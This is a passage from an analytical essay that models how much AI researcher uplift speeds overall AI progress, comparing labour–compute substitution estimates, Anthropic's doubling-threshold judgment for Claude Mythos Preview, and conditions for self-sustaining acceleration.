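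Their other model counts experiments close in size to the largest models, instead of raw compute. Those experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay because the largest models grew so fast. In this model, the same shift in spending suggests that companies couldn't do without the experiments, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research uses labor and experiments in fixed proportions.

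We can put both estimates into the constant-elasticity formula. Keeping compute fixed and giving labour a weight of 0.55,

overall research speedup = [0.55 × U^ρ + 0.45]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| σ between labour and compute | Speedup at U = 2.83 | Uplift needed for 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate) | 1x | No uplift is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.55x | 11x |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 1.77x | 3.5x |
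| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 1.92x | 3.0x |

The row for a σ of 0.5 is Amdahl's law, with compute as the part that AI doesn't speed up. Even if labour could replace compute perfectly, an uplift of 2.83x would give only about 2.0x, so for uplifts of this size the two estimates disagree mainly about how far below 2x the speedup falls. The disagreement matters much more for large uplifts, because with a σ of 0.5 the speedup can never exceed 2.2x.

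Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the close fit and may push the estimate of σ towards zero. Pricing compute differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the conclusion from substitutes to weak complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

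A thought experiment offers some support for giving labour a substantial weight. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same compute as a normal AI company but with fewer, less skilled employees who work 50 times more slowly. They guess that it would make progress at least 10 times more slowly than the normal company. With Greenblatt's exponents, the slower work alone makes progress 8.6 times slower, so the guess roughly fits his formula.

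But a large loss from slow labour doesn't imply an equally large gain from fast labour. At a σ of 0.5, making researchers 50 times slower slows progress by a factor of 28, while making them 50 times faster speeds progress up by a factor of only 2.2. The intuition about the slow company is therefore also consistent with a small gain from fast labour.

The Forethought interviews are another rough check. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30 times. If we count only the copies' 30-fold speed and ignore their number, the formula gives 6.5x, which is within the interviewees' range of 2x to 20x. Counting the full 900-fold increase in labour gives 42x, well above that range.

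Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling labour means making everyone work twice as fast, Greenblatt's exponents imply 1.46x as much progress from doubling labour alone and 1.37x from doubling compute alone. Hiring twice as many people would probably help less than doubling everyone's speed. A company could run this survey in a week, but the answers would be opinions.

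### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from hiring or buying chips. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold. In the model's system card, the company estimated that the roughly fourfold productivity gain its staff reported made overall progress less than twice as fast.

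That conclusion is compatible with a large researcher uplift. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83x is too small to double even algorithmic progress. An uplift of 4x would double algorithmic progress but speed up all AI progress by only 1.76x. The dates also differ, because the 2.83x comes from code merged in the second quarter of 2026. By the same method, the first-quarter figure of 5.8 times as much code gives an uplift of 2.4x and an algorithmic speedup of 1.6x.

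Anthropic also estimated that doubling its progress would take about 40x uplift, roughly ten times what it observed. If its model has the same form as Greenblatt's, this implies a labour exponent of only 0.19, and the observed 4x uplift would speed up progress by about 1.3x. Greenblatt's formula gives a 7.6x speedup for a 40x uplift, although that is outside the range in which he trusts it. Stronger complementarity could also explain Anthropic's estimate. With a σ of 0.5 and a labour weight of 0.51, a 40x uplift speeds up progress by 2x and a 4x uplift by 1.6x. Redwood Research's post calls for Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

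Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one capability score. Its best models' scores had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period starts, so capabilities may have improved at twice the old rate. Anthropic attributes the change to specific human discoveries, because the people involved said in interviews that AI had given them no significant help. It shared more details with external reviewers but considers them too sensitive to publish.

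The system card adds that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the faster rise is no evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can contribute. Greenblatt replies that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, we should expect a stronger one to cause more. He seems right, but his point matters only if AI caused the faster rise.

The absence of an AI-driven doubling is therefore consistent with researcher uplift at Anthropic of either 1.5x or 3x. Greenblatt guesses the uplift is about 1.55x, and he thinks well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

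### When a speedup would sustain itself

A speedup below 2x could still matter if each better model made the next one arrive sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point on the index is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

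In their model, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, with both tripling each year. Progress then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If staff went from no uplift to 4x over those 16 points, each point added about 9% to research effort.

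Even that figure is probably too high, because the 4x is likely an overestimate and covers only people's work, while research effort also includes compute. With Greenblatt's exponent, the gain per point falls to about 5%, a third of the threshold.

But these figures are averages, and recent points may have added much more than earlier ones. If the last nine points produced all of the fourfold gain, and we ignore compute, each would have just reached the threshold. In a note on the paper, METR calls the calibration very loose and says the evidence can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
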